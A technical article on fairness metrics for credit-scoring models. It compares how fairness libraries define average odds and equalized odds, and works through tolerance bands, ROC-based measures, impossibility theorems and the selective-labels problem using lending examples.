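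*The more the merrier* also has problems with terminology. It uses "balanced accuracy" for the average of the groups' plain accuracies, so its separation index is not a gap in what it calls balanced accuracy. Its definition of equal opportunity keeps the equation for people who default and drops the one for people who repay. Because the paper labels repayment as 1, this definition compares false approvals when it should compare false denials.

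### One name in the software, several formulas

Many analysts use a software library instead of writing out a formula. AIF360 defines the average odds difference as (a + b)/2 and keeps the sign. Its documentation calls this "a relaxed version of equality of odds" and says a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* similarly equates 0 with perfect fairness under equalized odds. Model 2 is a counterexample to both statements. A model that satisfies equalized odds always scores 0, but so does any model in which a and b cancel. In April 2024 a user reported to AIF360's developers that the metric "is wrongly represented as an equalized odds relaxation".

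AIF360's "average odds error" averages the absolute values of the two error gaps, so it equals zero only when both gaps do. MathWorks' *Explore fairness metrics for credit scoring model* uses the same measure under the name "average absolute odds difference".

"Average odds" can also refer to the balanced-accuracy gap. *About Algorithmic Fairness*, the documentation for a library from the investment company Fidelity, takes the FPR of group 1 minus that of group 2, then adds the TPR of group 2 minus that of group 1. Because the order is reversed in the TPR term, the result is (a − b)/2. For Model 1, "average odds" is therefore −0.10 under AIF360's formula and 0 under Fidelity's.

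Fairlearn, another open-source fairness toolkit, reports the larger gap by default and the mean absolute gap as an option. The option came from a code change titled *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support "average odds"*. One reviewer noticed that AIF360's formula let the two differences cancel, whereas the proposed code took absolute values first. Another was surprised that AIF360 allowed this, asking "isn't that the whole point of considering the FPR and TPR separately". A third participant would have preferred that people calculate the FPR and FNR separately, because in any average a very low rate of one error can offset a very high rate of the other.

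Using the larger of the two gaps as the score limits how much a small gap in one rate can offset a large gap in the other. If a lender has a TPR gap of 0.20 and eliminates its FPR gap, its score is still 0.20, while its mean absolute gap falls to 0.10. yardstick's *Equalized odds* function for the statistical language R also takes the larger gap. It uses specificity (1 − FPR) instead of the FPR, which gives the same result.

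With more than two groups, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest TPR from the largest, does the same for the FPR, and reports the larger difference. The two differences may involve different pairs of groups. For example, a bank's TPR gap could be widest between white and Black applicants and its FPR gap widest between white and Asian applicants, and a reader could not identify either pair from the single figure.

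| Software | Its name for the measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Average odds difference | (a + b)/2, with its sign |
| AIF360 | Average odds error | Mean absolute gap |
| Fidelity | Average odds | (a − b)/2, with its sign |
| MathWorks | Average absolute odds difference | Mean absolute gap |
| Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference | Larger gap, or mean absolute gap as an option |
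| yardstick | Equalized odds | Larger gap |

The sign of AIF360's average odds difference also depends on which outcome the analyst labels positive. If default is the positive class, the FPR gap becomes −b and the TPR gap becomes −a, so the formula gives −(a + b)/2 instead of (a + b)/2. Fidelity's formula still gives (a − b)/2, and the four measures defined with absolute values don't change either.

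### What an auditor would miss

An auditor who sees only the signed average index would pass Model 2, because it scores zero. But if the model had used Group A's rates in Group B, it would have approved 80 more of Group B's repayers and 20 fewer of its defaulters. These differences cancel in the index because Group B's approval rate is lower among repayers by exactly as much as it is higher among defaulters.

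An auditor who saw only the balanced-accuracy gap would make the opposite mistake and pass Model 1. The model is just as accurate in Group B, but it is stricter there with both applicants who would repay and those who would default, so Group B again loses 80 approvals of people who would have repaid.

The mean absolute gap and the larger gap are both 0.10 for each model, so an auditor using either measure would notice that both models have a problem but couldn't tell what it is. The two problems need different remedies. A lower cutoff for Group B would raise both of its rates, as Model 1 requires. Under Model 2, Group B's FPR is already too high and a lower cutoff would make it worse, so the lender has to predict repayment either better in Group B or worse in Group A.

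The pattern in Model 2 is easy to produce, as an example from the Fairlearn software shows. *Credit Loan Decisions* uses 2005 records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan and adds an artificial interest variable to recreate a disparity between women and men found in a private dataset. The model refuses too many women who would have repaid and approves too many women who go on to default. The two gaps therefore have opposite signs and would at least partly cancel in the signed average index. Fairlearn instead reports the larger gap, stating the assumption that both errors are equally costly.

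Keeping the sign doesn't solve the problem. In Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.metrics.average_odds_diff*, a negative result indicates bias against group A and a positive one indicates bias against group B. In its ten-person example, the model classifies everyone in group A correctly, two as positive and two as negative. In group B, it gives a positive prediction to two of the three people in the positive class and to all three in the negative class. The gaps, A minus B, are −1 for the FPR and +1/3 for the TPR, so their average is −1/3. If these were loan applicants, that score would indicate bias against group A under Holistic AI's rule, even though the lender approved every repayer and refused every defaulter in that group.

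Here the model's balanced accuracy is 1 in group A and 1/3 in group B. The balanced-accuracy gap and the mean absolute gap are both 2/3, and the larger gap is 1. The score of −1/3 correctly indicates that the model would give fewer positive predictions in group A if repayment rates were equal, but it does not measure whether those predictions are right.

An auditor can recover the two error gaps, a and b, from S = (a + b)/2 and D = (a − b)/2 if both keep their signs, because a = S + D and b = S − D. Without the signs, S and D give the sizes of the two gaps but not which size belongs to which gap or which group has the higher rate. Since recovering the gaps takes two numbers anyway, an auditor might as well publish a and b.

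### A tolerance of 0.1

Exact equality is unrealistic in real data, so some analysts accept any score between −0.1 and 0.1. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* applies this range to the average odds difference and the TPR gap "for practical reasons". Holistic AI's documentation also describes the range as acceptable. Neither source cites a law, experiment or calculation to support it.

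The 0.1 band appears to be a convention. It can't be justified by the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark under which one group's approval rate should be at least 80% of another's. *Algorithmic decision making methods for fair credit scoring* uses a related reference value of 0.2, but for approval rates. A ratio of 0.8 and a difference of 0.1 also coincide only when the higher rate is 50% and the lower is 40%. A 10-point difference gives a ratio of 0.89 if the rates are 90% and 80%, and 0.5 if they are 20% and 10%.

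Software developers don't agree on a limit either. In an example report from MathWorks, a model fails because its approval rates differ by 0.54, which exceeds the limit of 0.2. The model also has a mean absolute gap of 0.50, but there is no pass or fail result for that measure because the example sets no limit for it. The report lists a TPR gap of 0.39, so the FPR gap must be 0.61 for the two to average 0.50.

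The same band passes very different sets of models depending on the formula. If each model is plotted as a point, with its FPR gap on the horizontal axis and its TPR gap on the vertical, the models that pass on the signed average index lie in a diagonal strip. Those that pass on the balanced-accuracy gap lie in another strip at right angles to it. The models that pass on the mean absolute gap lie where the two strips overlap, in a diamond whose corners are on the axes, 0.2 from the origin. The models that pass on the larger of the two gaps lie in a square that extends 0.1 from the origin along each axis.

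| Measure | Largest single gap that can still score 0.1 or less |
|---|---|
| Signed average index | Any size, if the other gap cancels it |
| Balanced-accuracy gap | Any size, if the other gap matches it |
| Mean absolute gap | 0.2 |
| Larger gap | 0.1 |

A lender might approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in Group A, but 40% of repayers and 60% of defaulters in Group B. It would do better in Group B if it reversed every decision. The gap between Group A and Group B is +0.50 for repayers and −0.50 for defaulters, so the signed average index is zero, the middle of the band.

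A model can have a serious disparity even when its larger gap is within the accepted band. Suppose a lender approves 99% of repayers in Group A and 90% in Group B, and approves defaulters at the same rate in both groups. Its larger gap is 0.09, but it refuses 1% of repayers in Group A and 10% in Group B, so a creditworthy applicant in Group B is ten times as likely to be turned away. FNRs of 50% and 59% would produce the same gap, so a fixed band in percentage points can't distinguish the two cases.

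A hard limit also means that a very small difference can decide whether a model passes. Model 1's signed average index is exactly 0.10, which is outside the band if the endpoints don't count. If the lender had approved one more of Group B's 800 repayers, the index would have been 0.099 and the model would have passed.

Sampling error is much larger than that. If the 2,000 applicants are a random sample from each group's wider population, the standard error of Model 1's index is about 0.029, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.16. The audit therefore can't establish whether the true value is inside the band. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR gap, because the two groups contain only 300 defaulters between them. Fairlearn's lending example plots error bars around each group's rates, but a pass mark for a single combined score leaves this uncertainty out.

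Measures that use absolute values have a further problem in small samples, because random differences can't cancel across repeated audits if the auditor removes their signs. With samples of this size and rates like Model 1's, a model with no true gaps would still show a mean absolute gap of about 0.03 on average. A lender with fewer defaulters on record would tend to show a larger gap, and could fail the audit by chance alone.

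### Comparing scores without a cutoff

All the measures so far depend on where the lender sets its cutoff. The scores listed earlier for Model 1 show how much.

| Lowest score approved | FPR gap | TPR gap | Signed average index | Balanced-accuracy gap | Mean absolute gap | Larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
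| 0.72 | −0.80 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The credit scores are the same in every row. A lender can double three of the four measures by becoming slightly stricter, or reduce all four to zero by approving everyone.

One way to avoid choosing a cutoff is to compare the groups' whole ROC curves. If ROC_g(x) is the TPR that group g has when its FPR is x, the area between the curves is

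∫ |ROC_A(x) − ROC_B(x)| dx, with x running from 0 to 1.

This is the average absolute difference in TPR when both groups have the same FPR. For Model 1's scores, with straight lines joining the points, it is about 0.07. Analysts sometimes subtract the area under one curve from the area under the other instead. Those areas are 0.750 for Group A and 0.775 for Group B, a difference of 0.025. The curves cross, so Group B's advantage at low FPRs partly cancels Group A's advantage at high ones. Taking the absolute value before integrating prevents this cancellation, as it does in the mean absolute gap.

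Neither calculation with ROC curves can reveal a difference in leniency, because a curve depends only on how the score ranks people within a group. If the lender subtracted 0.5 from every score in Group B, the ranking and the curve would stay the same, but a cutoff of 0.80 would now refuse everyone in the group. The area between the curves is therefore similar to the balanced-accuracy gap. It shows whether the score ranks applicants better within one group than within another, and it can be zero even when the lender refuses all of Group B.

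To capture leniency as well, an analyst can average the gap between the groups over all possible cutoffs. For repayers, this average is the area between the two groups' TPR curves, plotted against cutoffs from 0 to 1. It is called the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' repayers' score distributions. *German Credit Risk*, an example from the fair-scoring software library, computes Wasserstein measures on German credit data for equal opportunity and for the corresponding comparison of FPRs, alongside measures that use ROC curves.

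For Model 1's scores, the average TPR gap across all cutoffs is 0.076 and the average FPR gap is 0.136. At the lender's own cutoff of 0.80, both are 0.10. Most of the average FPR gap comes from cutoffs between 0.60 and 0.72, where the lender would approve every defaulter in Group A and a fifth of those in Group B. A lender that breaks even at 0.80 would never choose such a cutoff. Averaging over all cutoffs therefore makes the measure depend on many policies instead of one, including some that nobody would adopt. The average is more suitable for a score that many lenders use with different cutoffs than for one lender's approval rule.

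### A measure built on ranked errors

In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) propose comparing the size of prediction errors instead of the decisions. They argue that a cutoff discards information about how severe an error is, because two applicants with very different predicted probabilities can receive the same decision. Scores can also affect pricing and manual review before any final decision.

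Their measure, Rank Graduation Fairness (RGF), starts with each applicant's prediction error. In the main version this is the absolute difference between the outcome, coded 0 or 1, and the predicted probability. The calculation then has four steps:

1. Rank all applicants together, from the smallest error to the largest.
2. Moving up the ranking, add up each group's errors as a share of the total error for everyone. This produces one cumulative curve per group.
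3. Spread the rest of the total error evenly along each group's curve, so that every curve ends at 1.
4. Add up the distances between the two groups' curves, divide by a measure of how unequal the errors are overall, and subtract the result from 1.

A score near 1 means the groups accumulate error in similar ways. To see where a disparity lies, Atif and Giudici recalculate the score for only the largest errors, then for progressively larger shares of the sample, and average the results into a measure called AURGF. They also retrain the model without each variable in turn to see whether the score improves. They present those changes as associations, not as evidence that a variable causes unfairness.

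The formula gives an RGF of about 0.81 for Model 1's scores, with repayment as the outcome. Group B makes up half the applicants but accounts for 62% of the total error, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups. An applicant with an accurate score of p has an expected error of 2p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5. More people in Group B have middling scores, so their outcomes are harder to predict. The RGF reflects this difference in certainty, which may be worth knowing, but the difference can exist even when the lender hasn't misjudged anyone's risk.

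RGF also combines the two kinds of error. A repayer with a score of 0.28 and a defaulter with a score of 0.72 both have an error of 0.72. If the model scored one group's repayers too low and the other group's defaulters too high by the same amount, RGF could not distinguish the two problems, although the first leads to false denials and the second to false approvals.

Unequal group sizes also affect the score, and Atif and Giudici warn that this can reverse comparisons between fair and unfair models. Under their formulas, if group labels were unrelated to the errors, the expected distance between the curves would reduce RGF by half the difference between the groups' shares of the sample. A fair model would score close to 1 with two groups of equal size, but only about 0.60 with groups of 90% and 10%. Comparing raw scores from two banks with different mixes of customers would therefore be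 misleading.

For this reason they add a permutation test. It subtracts the distance that group sizes alone would produce, then shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance creates a distance as large as the real one. They tried it on 5,000 simulated applicants, 10% of them in a minority group whose members had the same characteristics and acceptance chances as everyone else. In an unfair version, they added random noise to the minority's predictions only. The test distinguished the fair versions from the unfair ones, even where the raw scores did not.

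They then applied the method to mortgage applications recorded under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The test rejected equal treatment of the groups' errors for all four types of model they tried. Models built from decision trees gave the best combination of accuracy and RGF, and the models ranked differently than under older fairness criteria.

The outcome in the mortgage data is whether the lender denied the application, not whether the borrower repaid, so a prediction error means that the model failed to reproduce a past lending decision. If a lender had refused creditworthy applicants from one group, a model could still score well by predicting those refusals as reliably as the lender's other decisions. The measure can be calculated with repayment as the outcome, but then it needs the same information as the FPR and TPR, including whether refused applicants would have repaid.

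## Why differing repayment rates keep the gaps open

As Model 1 shows, a lender can use accurate scores and the same cutoff for everyone and still make errors at different rates in different groups. A group's repayment rate determines how its TPR, its FPR and the share of its approved applicants who repay are related. When repayment rates differ, a lender that equalizes two of these three measures across groups normally can't equalize the third.

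Researchers worked this out during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these similar rates made some gap in error rates unavoidable, because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

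### The identity

In lending terms, let p be a group's repayment rate and v the share of its approved applicants who repay. If the group has N applicants, the lender approves TPR × p × N repayers. For each of them it also approves (1 − v)/v defaulters, since repayers make up a share v of its loans. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by all (1 − p) × N would-be defaulters gives the FPR:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × TPR.

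Suppose a lender achieves a TPR of 0.80 and a v of 0.95 in both groups, and that 90% of Group A and 80% of Group B would repay. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the FPRs are then fixed:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 720 of 900 | 640 of 800 |
| Defaulters approved | about 38 of 100 | about 34 of 200 |
| FPR | 9 × (0.05/0.95) × 0.80 = 0.38 | 4 × (0.05/0.95) × 0.80 = 0.17 |

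The lender makes one bad loan for every 19 good ones in both groups. But Group A has more repayers and half as many defaulters, so a similar number of bad loans goes to a much larger share of its defaulters. A would-be defaulter in Group A, which repays more often, is more than twice as likely to get a loan as one in the other group.

Closing this gap would open another. If the lender cut Group A's FPR to 0.17 and kept v at 0.95, Group A's TPR would fall to 0.36. The lender could instead equalize both error rates with the lottery described earlier, which gives both groups a TPR of 0.73 and an FPR of 0.27. But then 96% of approved applicants in Group A repay and only 91% in Group B, so Group B's loans default about twice as often.

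There are two exceptions, though few lenders will meet either. Repayment rates may be equal, or v may be 1 in both groups, which makes both FPRs zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the second exception as a perfect classifier, which is slightly stricter than the identity requires. A lender that approved half the repayers in each group and no defaulters would also qualify.

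The conflict is less severe if small differences are acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. In experiments on five real datasets, they found models that nearly equalized the FPR, the FNR and predictive value across groups. They conclude that many such models exist if a small margin of error is allowed, even when the groups' underlying rates differ moderately. In the lending example, both groups can have a TPR of 0.80, with an FPR of 0.30 in Group A and 0.28 in Group B, if 96% of approved applicants repay in Group A and 92% in Group B. No gap exceeds four percentage points, but approved applicants in Group B default twice as often as those in Group A (8% versus 4%).

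### The same conflict in the scores

Chouldechova's result concerns decisions at a cutoff. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
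- People who would default have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This is true however the scores are produced, including by human judgment.

A short calculation shows why. Take 100 applicants with a calibrated score of 0.80. Twenty of them will default, and a perfect score would have given them 0, so their scores are too high by a total of 20 × 0.80 = 16. The other 80 will repay and should have scored 1, so their scores are too low by a total of 80 × 0.20 = 16. The two totals match at every score, and therefore across the whole group. If T is this total divided by the number of applicants in the group, then

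average score of defaulters = T/(1 − p), and average shortfall of repayers = T/p,

where the shortfall is 1 minus the score. The calibrated scores listed earlier for Model 1 give these values:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment rate p | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| T | 0.0792 | 0.1312 |
| Average score of defaulters | 0.792 | 0.656 |
| Average shortfall of repayers | 0.088 | 0.164 |

Defaulters have the same average score in both groups only if Group A's T is half of Group B's. Repayers have the same average shortfall only if Group A's T is an eighth larger than Group B's. Both can be true only if T is zero in both groups, which means that every repayer scores 1 and every defaulter scores 0.

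Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version of this result. As the permitted differences shrink towards zero, either the repayment rates must become nearly equal or prediction must become nearly perfect. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' finding, which allows differences of several percentage points.

To approach the perfect-prediction exception, a lender needs more informative data, because fitting a model better to the same data does not lead there. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that as a learned score approaches the best possible one for the available data, it gets closer to calibration but violates equalized odds more strongly.

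Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that the conflict extends to demographic parity. When repayment rates differ, an informative but imperfect score cannot satisfy any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and sufficiency, if the first two must hold at every cutoff. They also prove that no finite list of fairness tests can certify a model as fair, because some further test will reveal a difference as long as the groups' data differ. Their standard of fairness is demanding because it counts every difference in the data as a potential violation.

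### A calibrated score with equal error rates

Despite these theorems, a calibrated score can produce equal error rates at a single cutoff. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, point out that calibration applies to the scores, while equalized odds can apply to the decisions alone. Both can hold if, in each group, the share of approved applicants who repay is at least the cutoff and the share of refused applicants who would repay is below it.

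The lottery policy meets this test at a cutoff of 0.80. Suppose the lender gives one score to everyone the policy approves and another to everyone it refuses:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of approved applicants | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Score of refused applicants | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Each score equals the share of people with that score who repay, so the scores are calibrated. A cutoff of 0.80 gives both groups a TPR of 0.73 and an FPR of 0.27. Average scores still differ between the groups, both among repayers and among defaulters, as the theorem implies, and predictive parity still fails. Chance still matters because the lottery now determines which score some applicants receive.

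Reich and Vijaykumar tested a version that equalizes only the true positive rate (TPR). They used a US household survey to predict whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. They compared people with and without education beyond secondary school. Their hypothetical lender approves anyone with a score above about 0.9.

| Score | TPR, more / less educated | FPR, more / less educated | Lender's loss |
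|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, all data | 0.795 / 0.661 | 0.341 / 0.255 | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal TPRs | 0.727 / 0.727 | 0.299 / 0.339 | 0.532 |
| Most accurate, sensitive data left out | 0.603 / 0.518 | 0.202 / 0.230 | 0.591 |

Requiring calibration as well as equal TPRs cost the lender nothing extra. But equalizing the TPRs reversed the FPR gap and lowered the TPR of the more educated group. Leaving out sensitive data was worse for creditworthy people in both groups and for the lender. The survey did not cover loan applications, so this example shows how the method works but can't be used to predict its effects at a bank.

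### One constraint at a time

If a lender wants equality in the scores themselves, it can generally have only one kind. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, treat the average score of defaulters as a generalized FPR and the average shortfall of repayers as a generalized FNR. They then define a group's cost as a weighted sum:

cost = a × (average score of defaulters) + b × (average shortfall of repayers).

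The weights a and b can't be negative or both zero. Setting b to zero leaves only the generalized FPR, and setting a to zero leaves only the generalized FNR. Any other choice combines the two.

Calibrated scores can meet one such condition because making a group's scores less informative raises its T, and with it both averages. The lender can therefore try to raise one group's cost until it matches the other's. If the lender must also equalize a second cost with different relative weights, the two conditions require different values of T, and Pleiss and colleagues prove that only perfect prediction can satisfy both.

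Their procedure starts with calibrated scores and finds the group with the lower cost. The lender then picks members of that group at random and replaces their scores with the group's repayment rate. The scores remain calibrated, because a random selection from the group repays at the group's overall rate. The share of people to pick is

α = (higher cost − lower cost) / (cost with every score replaced − lower cost),

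where the denominator refers to the lower-cost group.

With a = b = 1, Model 1's combined error is 0.880 in Group A and 0.820 in Group B. If everyone in Group B scored 0.80, the group's combined error would be 0.80 + 0.20 = 1, an increase of 0.18. Matching Group A requires an increase of only 0.06, so the lender has to withhold information about 0.06/0.18, or one third, of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B before | Group B after |
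|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of defaulters | 0.792 | 0.656 | 0.704 |
| Average shortfall of repayers | 0.088 | 0.164 | 0.176 |
| Cost | 0.880 | 0.820 | 0.880 |

The costs are now equal, and so is balanced accuracy if it is calculated from average scores. But one error rate is still 0.088 higher in Group B than in the other group, and the other error rate is 0.088 lower. The gap between the two groups' repayers has grown from 0.076 to 0.088, because the lender equalized the combined measure by treating Group B's repayers worse.

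The procedure helps nobody in Group A, and it gives 333 people in Group B the same score of 0.80, although some have a 96% chance of repaying and others a 60% chance. The lender therefore approves all of them at a cutoff of 0.80 and refuses all of them at 0.81. At the 0.80 cutoff, balanced accuracy in the lender's decisions falls from 0.75 to 0.67 in Group B and stays at 0.75 in Group A, so equalizing the average scores creates a gap in decisions that Model 1 did not have.

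Sometimes the lender cannot meet even one constraint by withholding information. To equalize only the average score of defaulters, it would have to withhold information about 94% of Group B. Equalizing only the average shortfall of repayers is impossible, because Group A has the lower shortfall and replacing every Group A score with 0.90 would raise it only to 0.10, below Group B's 0.164.

Pleiss and colleagues had similarly mixed results on real data. In an income dataset, they could equalize the generalized FNR for women and men, but the gap in the generalized FPR grew. In a health dataset, a weighted cost was already almost equal for middle-aged and older people, so they had to change little. With COMPAS, no amount of withholding could equalize the generalized FPR. They prove that if a lender can't improve its scores for the higher-cost group, no calibrated alternative to withholding equalizes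 the cost with fewer errors. A lender that can improve those scores with better data would reduce the gap without making anyone else's scores worse.

A lender with calibrated scores can therefore sometimes close the balanced-accuracy gap even when it can't achieve equalized odds. Model 1's decisions are already an example. The theorem does not cover the signed average index, which adds the FPR to the TPR and so gives the FNR a negative weight. In the example, withholding could not bring a score-based version of that index to zero, because the average of the repayers' and defaulters' mean scores would always be at least 0.85 in Group A and at most 0.80 in Group B.

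### Applicants far from the cutoff

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, go further and argue that error rates are a poor way to detect unfair treatment. In their view, a lender treats people equally if it estimates each person's risk as well as it can and applies the same cutoff to everyone. Whether it does so depends on what happens to applicants at the margin, whose chance of repaying is close to the cutoff. The TPR and FPR also count applicants far from the cutoff, so they depend on the whole distribution of risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

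Suppose three groups of 1,000 applicants have perfectly calibrated scores, and the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0.80.

| | Group C | Group D | Group E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants and scores | 800 at 0.90, 200 at 0.60 | 500 at 0.90, 500 at 0.60 | 500 at 0.82, 500 at 0.68 |
| Repayment rate | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 720/840 = 0.86 | 450/750 = 0.60 | 410/750 = 0.55 |
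| FPR | 80/160 = 0.50 | 50/250 = 0.20 | 90/250 = 0.36 |

Every applicant in Groups C and D has either a 90% or a 60% chance of repaying. The lender approves everyone with a 90% chance and refuses everyone with a 60% chance, whichever group they belong to. The TPR gap is still 26 percentage points, because 500 people in Group D have a 60% chance, compared with 200 in Group C, and the lender refuses even those who would have repaid. Groups D and E have equal repayment rates and equal approval rates, but their error rates differ because the scores separate repayers from defaulters less well in Group E. Equal repayment rates therefore make equal error rates possible but don't guarantee them.

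To equalize the TPRs of Groups C and D, the lender could refuse 240 people in Group C who have a 90% chance of repaying, or approve about 320 people in Group D who have a 60% chance. Nearly 130 of those 320 would default. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that such policies can leave both groups worse off, since borrowers also suffer when they default.

A gap in error rates can also shrink because predictions get worse. Using the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the scores for Black defendants less informative. The share of Black non-reoffenders scored above the cutoff fell to the level for white non-reoffenders only when the scores for Black defendants were barely better than random. This counts against the argument by Hardt and colleagues that equalizing error rates rewards better prediction, at least as a general rule.

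Predictive parity has the same weakness. Economists have long used it as an "outcome test" of discrimination. If approved minority borrowers repay more often than approved white borrowers, the lender seems to be holding them to a higher standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) shows how the test can fail, with an example about police searches. Suppose white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test suggests bias against Black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

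The true bias can even be the reverse of what the rates suggest. In another of their examples, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. These figures fit a lower search threshold for the first group, but with different risk distributions they fit a lower threshold for the second equally well. Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds and the distributions together. When they did this for 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that the outcome test could mislead in practice too.

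A single cutoff and calibrated scores don't prove fair treatment either, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves show. A bank that wanted to exclude Black applicants could score people by zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants in each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, but the bank can refuse nearly everyone in the areas where most Black applicants live. In the example, a lender could give everyone in Group D a score of 0.75. That score is calibrated, and the cutoff of 0.80 excludes the whole group, including 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying. The TPR gap with Group C rises from 26 points to 86, which reveals a practice that a calibration check would miss.

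### Where the risk distributions come from

The infra-marginality argument takes the distribution of risk as given, but that distribution may itself result from injustice. If past discrimination left one group with less wealth, its members may default more often after losing a job or falling ill, and an accurate score will reflect that. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this point for criminal justice, where they attribute differences in reoffending to past social and economic discrimination. They answer that risk estimates can still be accurate, and that altering them to equalize error rates may not lead to better policy. A lender may assess everyone correctly and still refuse creditworthy people in the poorer group more often because of an injustice it did not cause. Whether the lender should make up for that injustice is an ethical question that can't be settled with statistics.

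Another reply is that the data may be wrong or incomplete. A score can accurately predict the outcome in the data but not the outcome that matters. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) describes a health tool that used patients' expected medical costs to measure how sick they were. Black patients faced more barriers to care, so their care cost less, and only 17.7% of the patients selected for extra help were Black. Correcting the bias would have raised that figure to 46.5%.

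Corbett-Davies and Goel consider lending less vulnerable to this problem, because failure to pay is exactly the event a lender wants to predict. But a lender can observe that event only among people who received loans. If it has rarely approved people in one group, its estimate of their risk may rest on a small and unusual sample.

If the repayment data are right, a TPR gap means that the lender refuses creditworthy people more often in one group than in another. It does not prove that the lender used a stricter cutoff for the group it refuses more often, or underestimated that group's chances of repaying. To find the cause, an investigator would have to check the cutoffs, test calibration within each group, and ask whether the lender ignored information that would have identified more good borrowers.

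That last check matters because the risk distribution depends on what the lender measures. Suppose the 500 people in Group D who score 0.60 have little credit history, and the lender could use their rent records to separate them into 250 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 250 with a 30% chance. The original scores were perfectly calibrated, and the group's repayment rate is still 75%. But with the rent records and the same cutoff of 0.80, the lender would approve 250 more people, of whom 225 would repay. Group D's TPR would rise from 0.60 to 0.90, higher than Group C's 0.86.

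## What the measures show on real loans

Lenders never find out whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid, so nobody can calculate the TPR or FPR for all applicants without estimating the missing outcomes. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid, an auditor may be unable to tell which group's creditworthy applicants fare worse. Suppose an auditor of Model 1 knows only whether approved applicants repaid. In Group B, 560 approved applicants repaid, and the lender refused 400 people. The group's TPR is 100% if none of those 400 would have repaid and 58% if all would have. Group A's TPR is somewhere between 74% and 100%. The TPR gap could therefore be anything from 42 points against Group B to 26 points in its favor.

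### What a loan book leaves out

A lender cannot learn its current rule's error rates from the loans that rule approved, because the TPR and FPR are both 100% in every group and all the gaps are zero. Loans from an earlier, looser policy are more informative. Suppose that policy approved everyone Model 1 would approve, plus a random fifth of the other applicants.

| | All applicants: A, B | Gap | Loan book: A, B | Gap |
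|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80, 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.95, 0.92 | −0.03 |
| FPR | 0.30, 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.68, 0.56 | −0.13 |

Most of the people Model 1 refuses are missing from the loan book, so the measured TPR and FPR are both too high. This makes false denials look rarer than they are and false approvals look more common. The measured TPR gap is smaller than the true gap, the measured FPR gap is larger, and the balanced-accuracy gap appears to be 0.05 when it is really zero.

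If the loan book contains everyone the model approves and a random share s of those it refuses, then

apparent TPR = TPR / (TPR + s(1 − TPR)),

and the same formula holds for the FPR. An earlier lender that was more generous to one group can therefore create a gap where none exists. Suppose the true TPR is 0.80 in both groups, but s is 0.2 in Group A and 0.5 in Group B. The apparent TPRs are 0.95 and 0.89. Group B seems worse off only because the earlier lender gave more of its members a chance.

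Loan officers don't choose at random either. They may approve a low scorer because of something the data don't record, such as an unusually secure job. Low scorers who got loans would then repay more often than those who were refused would have. An analyst who assumed the two groups were equally likely to repay would overestimate how many creditworthy people the lender refused, and so overestimate the FNR.

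### Ways around the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to lend to a random sample of the people whom the model refuses. If Model 1's lender did this for 100 of the 400 people it refused in Group B, about 60 would repay, and the lender could estimate the group's TPR as roughly 0.67 to 0.73 with 95% confidence. If a default costs four times what a good loan earns, those 100 loans would lose about as much as 100 good loans earn, or a tenth of the lender's profit from both groups.

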